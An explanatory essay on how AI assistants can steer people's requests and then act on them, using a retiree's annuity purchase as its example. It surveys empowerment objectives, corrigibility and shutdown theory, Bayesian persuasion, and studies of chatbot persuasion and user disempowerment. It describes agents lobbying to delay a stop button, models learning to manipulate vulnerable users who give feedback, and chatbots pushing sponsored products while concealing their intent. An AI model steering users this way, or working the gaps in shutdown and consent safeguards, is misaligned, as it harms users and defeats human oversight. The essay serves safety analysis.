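# Consent produced by an AI assistant's own suggestions and framing

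## How an assistant can end up obeying its own advice

Consent is a person's agreement that makes it permissible to do something to or for them that would otherwise be impermissible. Designers of AI assistants rely on it heavily, mostly by having the assistant defer to people, which means doing what they request because they requested it, even when the assistant's own objective favours something else. This protects people as long as their requests are their own. But an assistant also makes suggestions, argues for them and chooses the words that describe them, all of which can change what a person requests. When the assistant then carries out the request, it may be mostly following its own advice.

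An assistant can obey its own advice only if it both recommends a course of action and carries it out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines such assistants as artificial agents that communicate in ordinary language and that plan and execute sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. It adds that the features that make them useful, such as fluent conversation and personalisation, also leave people vulnerable to inappropriate influence. Giving the user final approval only partly solves this problem. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express even when they make the final decision. According to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), someone can also have the final choice over whether to use what an AI has produced and still lack control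 over the action that follows.

### The annuity

Suppose a retired person asks an assistant to look over their savings. The assistant recommends an annuity, a contract in which an insurer takes a lump sum and pays a fixed income for life. Once the money has gone into this one, nobody can take it out. The person says "yes, do that", and the assistant buys it.

Nothing in the story is sinister. The annuity may well be a good idea, and the assistant may have told no lies about it. Anyone who reads the log afterwards will find a clear request that the assistant followed, counting a yes to the assistant's own proposal as a request. But the person only agreed to "that", and the assistant supplied everything the word refers to.

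### Assistants that keep options open

One family of assistants ought to balk at this purchase. Their designers built them to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes that person can bring about. The unit is the bit. Someone who can choose freely among 8 outcomes, each of them certain to follow from the choice, has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, since three yes-or-no decisions are enough to pick out any one of the eight. With 2 outcomes to choose from, the figure is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With a single outcome it is 0, however pleasant that outcome may be. (The power objective of Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, gives the same log₂ k for a sure choice among k goals.)

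Empowerment is lower when chance affects the outcome. In the general definition, it is the largest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the resulting state, which is the most an observer could learn about that state from knowing what the person did. If eight buttons all start the same lottery, the observer learns nothing about the result from seeing which one the person pressed, so the buttons together are worth 0 bits. Options count even if nobody uses them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents in separate locked rooms, where the one with a key has more empowerment even if it never chooses to leave.

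This approach appeals to designers because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) rewarded an assistant for meeting the general requirements of a task, plus a weight times its estimate of the human's empowerment. The first test used a simulated grid where heavy blocks hemmed in a person at the centre. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal, with every square as a candidate, got the person there in 50% of trials, compared with 100% for the empowerment assistant. Goal inference succeeded just as often, and in fewer steps, when the assistant had a short list of candidates that included the true goal, so empowerment's advantage lies in cases where the goal is hard to infer.

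Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site, with a software copilot sharing the controls. Adding a rough stand-in for empowerment to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. But when the researchers set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. They attributed this to an excessive priority on stability. The behavior also fits a reward for keeping options open, since a craft in the air can still go to many places and landing ends the game.

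*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) took the idea to larger simulated settings, including a cooperative cooking game. It used "effective empowerment", which measures the influence of a person's actions given how that person actually behaves, rather than the most influence they could have. It also proved that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees the human a minimum level of average reward. One assumption is that the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, so the result concerns an average over many goals and does not guarantee anything about the retired person's own goal. Another is that, given unlimited time, the human can reach any state, which is no longer true after an irreversible purchase.

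*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to language models. It describes coding assistants trained to complete only the text that a model can easily predict and to stop where a real decision begins. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than the baseline. A savings adviser that worked the same way might gather the statements and do the sums, then stop before choosing a product.

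Suppose the retired person's savings let them do 8 distinct things, such as move house, help a child with a deposit or travel for a year. If buying the annuity leaves them only 2 options, including any that the steady income makes possible, their empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1. An assistant whose reward is empowerment would steer away from the purchase.

How stubbornly it would do so depends on the version. Options that the person would almost never take up add little to the measure that Myers and colleagues use, so losing them lowers it only slightly. Heitzig and Potham also expect an assistant that maximises a discounted measure of that kind to obey a command right away, presumably because a command that nobody carries out gives the person no influence. So such an assistant has a reason not to buy the annuity unprompted, but may readily buy it when told to.

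### Letting a request win

An assistant that resisted the person would be a poor design anyway, because people often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that hinders families from having children. Buying a house or signing a long contract also rules out options. Losing an option can even leave a person freer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* cites an argument that closing off voluntary euthanasia increases patients' autonomy because it frees them from family pressure to use it. A retired person might like an annuity for a similar reason, since relatives cannot ask to borrow money that has already gone into it.

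The natural fix for an assistant that aims to keep a person's options open is a consent override, a rule that the assistant must not reduce the person's empowerment unless the person asks it to. The reasoning is sound up to a point. People know things about their own lives that a count of their options leaves out, and their requests let the assistant take that knowledge into account.

The override treats the person's request as evidence independent of the assistant, but in the annuity case the request came largely from the assistant's own recommendation. The person's agreement then removed the only restriction on the purchase. This can happen without any bad intent. Such a restriction limits the assistant only on actions it has not first persuaded the person to take.

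An invented example shows how much the evidence weakens. Suppose 10 of 100 retired people already want an annuity. If the assistant never mentions annuities, perhaps 9 of those 10 ask for one, and 1 of the other 90 asks because of a misunderstanding. Nine of the 10 requests then reflect an earlier wish. Suppose instead that the assistant recommends an annuity to all 100, and that the 10 who already wanted one say yes, along with 50 of the others. Now only 10 of the 60 requests reflect an earlier wish, so the share has dropped from nine in ten to one in six. The override still treats all 60 requests the same way it treated the 10 in the first case.

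*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) argues that people who are free to ignore advice in any single exchange can still lose control over many exchanges with a system that can only advise. This addresses the objection that the 50 were free to say no. In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, and ε can rise as the person uses the system. For example, someone asks for driving directions, finds them usually right and stops checking. A year later they follow the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. Similarly, a retired person who has had a year of sound advice on electricity tariffs and insurance renewals may have a high ε when deciding about the annuity.

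The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plan, and it leaves changes in what a person wants to future work. So it can describe the retired person who says yes out of habit, but not one who says yes because the assistant gave them good reasons or changed what they want.

### What valid consent requires

Some of the 50 extra yeses therefore have value, and an account of consent has to distinguish them from the rest. The fullest account comes from medicine, where valid consent has three standard conditions: capacity, information and voluntariness. *Consent to treatment*, a page for patients from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), explains all three. A person has capacity if they understand the information and can use it to make a decision. They are informed if they have been told the benefits and risks of the treatment, whether there are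 reasonable alternatives, and what will happen if it does not go ahead. Their decision is voluntary if they make it themselves, without pressure from medical staff, friends or family.

A retiree can consent to the annuity purchase even though the assistant thought of it, just as a patient can consent to an examination that the doctor proposed and will perform. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, one party can consent to another's act whether or not the other party initiated the offer. The retiree's capacity to consent isn't a problem either, since being retired doesn't suggest a lack of it.

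There is real doubt about whether the person was adequately informed, because everything they know about the annuity may have come from the assistant that was about to buy it. If the assistant never mentioned a smaller annuity or gradual withdrawals, or never described what would happen if the person left the savings alone, the person did not receive the information required under the NHS definition, even if everything they read was true.

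Whether the consent was voluntary is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses three possible barriers to voluntariness: coercion, which is roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they consent; an offer so alluring that it clouds judgment; and the lack of any decent alternative. The retired person faced none of these. The assistant did use emphasis, ordering and a confident tone, and whether that kind of influence can invalidate consent depends on which theory of manipulation one accepts. Even in medicine, the question is unsettled for mild cases, such as a doctor who begins and ends a prognosis with the hopeful news.

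In medicine, consent should also be more robust when the stakes are higher, and more robust still when the practitioner has a conflict of interest or works unsupervised. If the same applies to money, a purchase that ties up someone's savings for life would need very robust consent. The NHS page advises securing consent for a major procedure well in advance, and patients may withdraw it at any time before the procedure starts. In the annuity case, the assistant that gives the advice also makes the purchase, and may do so within a second or two of the user saying yes.

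### Informing, forming and creating a wish

How much the person's consent should count also depends on what they wanted before the conversation began. An assistant can inform an existing wish. The retired person already wants a guaranteed income for life and learns from the assistant that a product provides it. An assistant can also make a vague wish specific. The person is uneasy about money running out, which could have led them to a tighter budget or a part-time job, but after talking to the assistant they want an annuity. Or it can create a new wish. The person only wanted to know whether their fees were too high and had never worried about outliving their money, but they come away wanting an annuity because the assistant raised that fear and then suggested an annuity to address it.

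All three end in an assistant-shaped request, meaning one that the person would not have made, or not in that form, without the assistant's suggestions or framing. That label alone doesn't settle whether the consent is sound, because it also covers someone who had simply never heard the word "annuity". It would be strange to call their consent defective because somebody told them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, similarly counts people as choosing autonomously if they weigh the AI's input against their own judgment and make a deliberate choice, even if the outcome is poor. Creating a wish isn't always wrong either, since good teachers do it as part of their job. But when the assistant has created the wish, nothing the person wanted beforehand supports the request, so the soundness of the consent depends entirely on the quality of the influence.

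The middle case is probably very common. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that people often form preferences on the spot, from the wording and comparisons in front of them, instead of consulting a stable internal ranking. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, most often when their preference was weak or uncertain beforehand. A retired person with a vague worry fits that description. Saying yes to the annuity may make them keener on it, so their satisfaction a week later would be poor evidence of what they wanted before the assistant spoke.

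A user may ask about savings, get a recommendation and reply "yes, do that" whether the assistant informed a wish the user already had, helped the user form one or created one. An assistant that applies the consent override based only on the words in the log can't tell which of these happened.

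## Why an assistant that obeys requests can gain by shaping them

An assistant that may act only on request scores better on its own objective when people request what that objective favours. Suppose its training rewards completed purchases. It is rewarded if a retired person agrees to buy an annuity, but not if they leave their savings alone. It can follow every request exactly and still raise its score by influencing which requests it gets. Nobody has to design this incentive deliberately, since it follows from having an objective and needing someone's permission to pursue it.

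### Two decisions with a request in between

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) examines whether people can switch off an advanced AI system. It simplifies the situation to a chain of five variables, D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U. D₁ is the system's first decision, which affects H, the human's request. D₂ is the system's response to that request, S is whether the system shuts down, and U is how well things turn out for the human, with 0 as a neutral level. The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. At D₁, it can steer the conversation so that the person doesn't want to leave. At D₂, if the person asks to stop anyway, it can stop or open a new chat window.

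The annuity case follows the same chain. The recommendation is D₁, the person's answer is H, and the assistant's choice to buy or hold off is D₂. A consent override governs only D₂.

Carey and Everitt define three properties that together cover the whole chain:

- **Obedience** means that the system certainly shuts down if the human requests it, or P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. The "do" means that we imagine someone setting the request from outside. The system must therefore be ready to stop even in situations where its own earlier behaviour makes sure that nobody asks.
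- **Vigilance** belongs to the human, who requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that they would fare better with the system off. The expectation has to be correct given how the system really behaves, so someone who trusts a misleading assistant doesn't count as vigilant. Asking for shutdown too often is fine.
- **Caution** means that shutting the system down leaves the human no worse than neutral on average, or E[U with S=0] ≥ 0. Without it, a system could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never switch it off.

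A system that is obedient, cautious and keeps the human vigilant provably benefits that human, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. When the human's information implies that continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the system to stop and an obedient system complies. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the system had always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping gives an expected utility of at least 0.

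Carey and Everitt concede that this leaves a gap. The three properties rule out threats, deception and withheld information as ways to avoid shutdown, but the system may still influence the person's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown. It can do so as long as it also does enough good that a vigilant person would let it carry on. Their example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A savings assistant could do this on a small scale by finding the retired person £900 a year in needless fees while talking them into an annuity that leaves them £500 a year worse off. They would still be £400 a year better off overall, so they would have no reason to switch it off.

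The gap is wide because people hardly ever ask an assistant to shut down. Carey and Everitt focus on shutdown because a system that has stopped is unlikely to resist further correction. That makes sense for a system running out of control, but it helps less with a single irreversible purchase, which is complete before anyone thinks of shutting the system down.

### Lobbying against the stop button

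An agent that obeys stop requests can still have an incentive to influence them. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps, building either ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each step. The agent always earns 1 point for each electric car. For each petrol car, it earns 2 points until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. If the agent doesn't interfere, the public presses the button at the end of step 6.

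In each step, the agent can also make one fewer petrol car and use that capacity to lobby, which moves the button press earlier or later. Holtman defines the agent's lobbying power as the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press. This number reflects the agent's intelligence, loopholes in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist.

| Lobbying power | What the agent does |
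|---|---|
| 0 | Builds petrol cars for 6 steps, then switches to electric when people press the button |
| 0.1 | Lobbies once, and the press comes one step later |
| 0.5 | Lobbies from the very first step until just before the press, then switches to electric |
| 1 | Builds at full capacity for 5 steps, then lobbies until the press comes at the end of the factory's life |
| 5 | Lobbies about one step in five, and people never press the button |

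Each step of lobbying means one fewer petrol car, a loss of 2 points. Each step of delay lets the factory earn up to 20 points from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. Lobbying therefore increases the agent's total reward unless it is very weak, even though the reward has no term for lobbying. The agent switches to electric cars as soon as people press the button, so anyone who checked only whether it obeyed would find no fault.

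The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the agent with the most influence spends little of its time using that influence. Counting how often an assistant tries to persuade people is therefore a poor measure of its influence. However, Holtman's agent predicts its toy world perfectly, which no real assistant can do, so the simulation demonstrates the incentive but not how strong it is in practice.

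### The valet and the photo albums

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, describes influence that is much harder to recognise than lobbying. Corrigibility is an AI system's openness to correction, which he defines as roughly "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control". In his example, an ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't get through all of them, so a valet who puts the nicest pictures of one grandnephew on top can change the will using only genuine photos.

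Here the decent course is fairly clear. The valet can bring a representative selection of photos, or ask the billionaire what he wants to judge by and choose photos accordingly. But suppose the billionaire decides to leave his money to a good charity and has only vague, jumbled ideas about what makes a charity good. The valet could draw his attention to administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or talk mostly about animals. Each approach fits what the billionaire already believes but leads to a different will, and the valet has no neutral option comparable to a representative selection of photos.

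Armstrong concludes that a list of forbidden methods can't be enough, because an AI system could avoid lies, threats and emotional abuse and still get the same result through an hour of pleasant conversation. He thinks one has to judge influence by its outcome, comparing what the person ends up wanting with an idealised version of what they should want. But a system that could do that would already have worked out the person's values, so deferring to the person would add little.

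Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the system's aim matters more than its methods. A user can ask what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it is trying to make them believe something in particular, they can object, and a corrigible system will stop. If it lies, it has to keep the lie consistent through every follow-up question, and that failure is far more blatant and easier to catch. Armstrong answered that truthful replies can mislead too. The valet could truthfully say that he is trying his best to help the billionaire write his will.

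Wei Dai described a system with no hidden aim that openly offers to go through the arguments for and against some view. It is honest throughout, but gives certain kinds of argument too much weight. The user can question it for as long as they like, receive honest answers, and still come away convinced of something false. Dai also asked whether the system should answer to the user as they were before the conversation or as they are after it. Christiano said it should answer to the current user, because only then can the user's objections keep correcting the system. Dai replied that the system can then change the standard it is judged by. For example, a retired person who has come to like annuities through talking to an assistant will probably approve of the conversation that persuaded them.

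Christiano accepted that protecting people from this kind of drift is an open problem, though he ranked it below getting systems to try to help at all. He also doubted that AI would change people's values more than compulsory schooling or the decline of religion had. His test still seems useful because it would expose an assistant that pushed annuities to earn a commission, but it wouldn't catch one that sincerely overrates guaranteed income. For that case, he suggested that a system should be conservative about irreversible commitments, which include annuities.

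### A user who knows exactly what the assistant is doing

Understanding an assistant's bias helps a user correct for it less than one might expect. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who must report the full result of any investigation but may choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge is perfectly rational and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get a conviction, but the prosecutor can still get twice as many defendants convicted as are guilty.

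Their numbers also apply to an assistant that seeks approval for its plans. Suppose 30 out of every 100 plans suit the user, who approves a plan if it is at least 50% likely to suit. An assistant that gives no useful information gets no approvals, since 30% is too low. An assistant that recommends only the suitable plans gets 30. It can get an average of 60 by recommending all 30 suitable plans and, with probability 3/7, each of the 70 unsuitable ones. This adds 30 unsuitable plans on average, so a recommended plan is 50% likely to suit and the user still approves it.

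The user knows this rule, so when they see a recommendation, they work out that the chance of a suitable plan is 30/(30 + 30), or exactly 50%, and they approve. All 60 recommended plans go ahead, and half of them are unsuitable. The assistant can't recommend any more unsuitable plans, because with 31 the chance would fall to 30/61, just under half, and the user would refuse everything. Rationality only requires that the user's beliefs average out to the true share of suitable plans, which is 30%. They do here, because 60% of the time the user thinks a plan is 50% likely to suit, 40% of the time they know it won't, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

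The assistant can do all this without making a false statement, by choosing, like the valet, what the person sees. It could pick a check that every suitable plan passes, but that three in seven unsuitable plans also pass, and report the results accurately. For annuities, the check might be whether the plan pays more each year than the person's savings account.

The example also shows how weak Carey and Everitt's guarantee can be. The user refuses whenever refusing is better, the assistant obeys, and refusing leaves the user no worse off, so vigilance, obedience and caution all hold. If a suitable plan counts as +1, an unsuitable one as −1 and a refusal as 0, the user's total benefit is 30 − 30 = 0. This satisfies the theorem, which guarantees only that the benefit won't be negative. But the user would have done equally well by refusing every plan, and an honest assistant would have given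 them a benefit of 30.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader can achieve as much with just a recommendation that the other party always follows as with more elaborate information. So a user who accepts every recommendation may be reasoning correctly and still gain nothing from them.

The model assumes that the persuader fixes a rule in advance, can't depart from it, and lets the other party see it. An assistant may meet the first condition, since one trained model answers many users in much the same way. But its users don't know the rule, which can leave them worse off. If they wrongly believe that the assistant recommends only suitable plans, it can recommend all 100 and get 100 approvals, 70 of them for unsuitable plans.

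### What user ratings reward

The prosecutor's job creates an incentive to win convictions, and training could give an assistant a similar incentive to win approval. Developers commonly have people compare or rate a model's answers, train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgments, and use its scores as a reward. Some also consider training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before anyone knows how the advice will turn out.

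In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to find by sampling ordinary conversations. However, experiments with simulated users don't show how often this happens in deployed products.

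*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million real conversations from a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, a consumer chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

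The ratings measured the potential for three kinds of harm: distorted beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values. The study calls all of these disempowerment. This definition doesn't depend on how many outcomes a person can bring about, so someone who buys an annuity because of a false belief is disempowered no matter how many options they have left.

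Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more frequent when the subject was personal, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Distorted action comes closest to the annuity case. Typically the assistant wrote complete messages or step-by-step plans, and users accepted them unchanged and came back for the next instruction. Relationships were the most frequent subject, though money was also common. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and immediately regretted it, feeling that the words weren't theirs. The study found signs of actual distorted action in 0.018% of conversations, which is probably an undercount, because people who regret following advice may never return to say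 so. In most of these exchanges, the users had asked what to do.

The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of any of the three kinds, got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell well below average when the conversation showed, often through expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't realized it was false. So ratings reflect harm only if the user discovers it before rating the conversation.

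These ratings don't prove that users prefer being steered, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less directive answer. People who ask for a script may just be pleased to get one, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern could reflect a lasting wish to defer. But using these ratings as a training reward would strengthen the steering either way.

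Developers don't have to use raw ratings, and the researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger samples. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have grown with the sample size. That share changed little. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but the preference model didn't discourage such answers either.

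### Taking away the incentive

One remedy is to remove the assistant's incentive to shape requests. Holtman tried this in the car factory example by adjusting the reward by hand, with lobbying power set at 0.6. When the reward for an electric car after the button press was raised from 1 point to 1.5, the agent still lobbied to delay the press. It stopped lobbying at exactly 2 points, but at 2.5 it lobbied for people to press the button sooner. The incentive disappears only when the two outcomes are worth the same to the agent, and designers can't count on guessing the necessary reward beforehand.

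Under utility indifference, the agent itself calculates how much reward it would lose by obeying a stop request, and it receives that amount as compensation when the request arrives. A savings assistant on this scheme would receive the same reward whether the user said "leave my money where it is" or "buy the annuity". But the agent then makes its early decisions as if the stop request would never come. It might, for example, set up helper programs that don't obey the off switch.

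A variant called causal indifference fixes this problem. The agent plans for both requests and treats each one as if someone else had set it. In Carey and Everitt's notation, it maximises E[Rᴺ | do(H=1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H=0)], where Rᴺ is its reward for the normal task and Rˢ is its reward for shutting down properly. The two terms have fixed weights, so the agent can't raise its score by making one request more likely.

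*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea from stop requests to anything that a system shouldn't use as a means to its ends. The paper calls such things "delicate", and people's preferences are a leading example. The method needs a baseline, meaning the situation without the assistant's influence. For the annuity, the designer might take as the baseline an assistant that simply lists the available products, and estimate what the person would want after seeing the list. The designer then scores the real assistant's recommendation against that estimate, whatever the person actually wants, so persuading them no longer improves the score.

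In a toy example from the same paper, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. A path-specific objective scores the agent as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

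People often want an assistant to respond to changes in what a user wants, when it didn't try to cause those changes. But this also means that an assistant that accidentally led a user to want an annuity would act on that wish like any other request.

Such accidents may be common. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

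Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to harm it. The paper compares this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but withstands any amount of random fumbling. Political beliefs might be stable in this way, since people meet arguments from all sides. A vague worry about running out of money that the person has never had to put into words probably isn't stable.

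Carey and Everitt construct a case in which both kinds of indifference fail outright. The system makes a manipulative first move because the move earns it a little extra reward whatever the human then requests. As a result, some people who want a shutdown don't ask for one. The human's average outcome is −1/4, worse than the 0 they would get from shutting the system down. Something similar could easily happen with an assistant whose training favours confident answers because users find them clear. Training would reward the confident tone whatever the person decided about the annuity, and more people would say yes as a side effect.

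Indifference also weakens the incentive to inform people. A clear explanation of how annuities work will change what some people request, and an indifferent objective doesn't reward that change. Carey and Everitt therefore propose a different algorithm, which treats obedience, vigilance and caution as strict constraints on whatever else the system pursues. But checking vigilance and caution exactly requires knowing what is good for the person, and a system that knew that would have little need for their requests. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan in front of the person.

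Armstrong, who worked on indifference methods himself, writes in *The limits of corrigibility* that at best they turn manipulation from a process with a goal into a random walk. That would be a real improvement across a large number of users, because the errors would no longer all favour the assistant's objective. Even this is optimistic when a side effect consistently pushes users in one direction, as a confident tone does. And a retired person who buys one irreversible annuity has no further annuity choices that could offset an error in the first.

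## How suggestions, defaults and wording change what people ask for

An assistant's incentive to shape requests matters only if it can shape them. It chooses which options to mention, orders and words them, and proposes one that goes ahead if the person simply agrees. It may also argue for an option, and can tailor the argument to what it knows about the person. Researchers have measured the effects of many of these methods, and the results range from no detectable effect to changing a majority of people's choices.

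### Which options appear, and in what order

People can't ask for a product they have never heard of, so leaving an option out is the surest way to prevent a request for it. A retired person whose assistant lists three annuities may never ask about gradual withdrawals from savings. When there are many options, an assistant has to leave some out. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a chatbot searched a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, and each search returned five.

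The experiment tested how far a seller could steer people among the books that appeared. The researchers recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers and asked each to pick one book to receive. Behind the scenes, software randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

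One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top of the results, and 22.4% chose one, which is too close to 20% to rule out chance. A second group used a chatbot that also showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, with its original blurb. In that group, 26.8% chose a sponsored book, which is reliably above 20% but not reliably above the search page group's rate. So order had a small effect at most. Order might matter more for annuities, because most people can tell from a blurb whether they would like a novel, but few can judge an annuity from its description.

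### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing or accepts. When an assistant ends its advice with "Shall I buy it?", the purchase becomes the default, because accepting takes one word and anything else takes more effort.

Columbia Business School summarises a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues that pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. If two options are otherwise equally popular, a shift of 0.68 means that about 63% of people choose an option when it is preselected and about 37% when it isn't. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pooled 14 results on defaults and found an average shift of 0.58, with a wide margin of error (0.17 to 1.00).

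These averages have two problems. First, the studies disagree. White and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Limits of Defaults* that about 98% of the variation among the results Jachimowicz pooled reflects real differences between studies, not chance, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. The second problem is publication bias. Small studies give noisy results, and if journals mostly print the ones that happened to find a large effect, the published average will be too high.

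The best-known attempt to correct for this bias concerns nudges in general, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option available. Mertens and colleagues pooled many nudge studies and found a small to medium average effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data by fitting many models of how publication bias might work and giving the most weight to those that predicted the data best.

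| Kind of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Changes to the structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Changes to the information given, the nearest category to wording | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Nudges of any kind in financial decisions | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The evidence on structure is inconclusive, since the corrected figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.43. For information, however, the data fit an average effect of zero about 34 times better than they fit some effect. A second team, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, corrected the data differently in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022). Their overall estimate was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

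None of this proves that defaults don't work. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original and corrected averages are meaningless because the studies they combine are too different. A corrected average near zero can include some defaults that work very well and others that backfire. Corrections can also go too far. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, describes a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses in which the average nudge effect was 0.27 before a correction for small studies and 0.004 after it. But the review also cites trials by two government nudge units that found an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, which is above zero but much smaller than the 8.7 found in academic journals.

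In four experiments and four pilot studies, *The Limits of Defaults* found that defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. This should concern designers of chat interfaces, where a user can accept an assistant's proposal within seconds of reading it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* also cites evidence that the effect of a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the nudged option. If so, a default mainly leads people to ask for things they already wanted, and it takes something stronger to make them want something new.

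### Wording

Framing means choosing how to describe an option. An annuity, for example, can truthfully be described as "a guaranteed income for life" or as "money you can never take out again". The corrected average effect of 0.00 for information nudges suggests that small changes to a fixed text usually achieve little. But an assistant writes a new description of every option, and can keep doing so for as long as the person keeps talking.

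Salvi and colleagues showed a third group the same chat interface, again with sponsored books first, but instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose those books. The share who did so rose from 26.8% to 61.2%. Since the layout hadn't changed and the sponsored books were selected at random, the increase must have come from what the chatbot wrote. A fourth group got the same persuasion, but with a "Sponsored" label on each promoted product and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. For a fifth group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people while concealing its intention.

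| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
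| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The researchers calculated the detection score by asking participants which books they thought the system had favoured, then working out what proportion of those were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no favouritism scored 0.

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, though this comparison is slightly less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited the last two groups a few weeks after the first three. The chatbots ran on five models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. No model was significantly more persuasive than another, so the ability to steer people seems common to leading models of that generation.

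The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but the strongest predictors of success were adding caveats to the other books and giving them short, flat descriptions. Sponsored books got 67 more words on average. Outright fabrication was rare. The models chose when to use each technique, so these are correlations and may partly reflect which conversations were easy to win. An assistant advising on savings could easily do the same thing by mentioning every real drawback of gradual withdrawals and describing the annuity warmly and at length.

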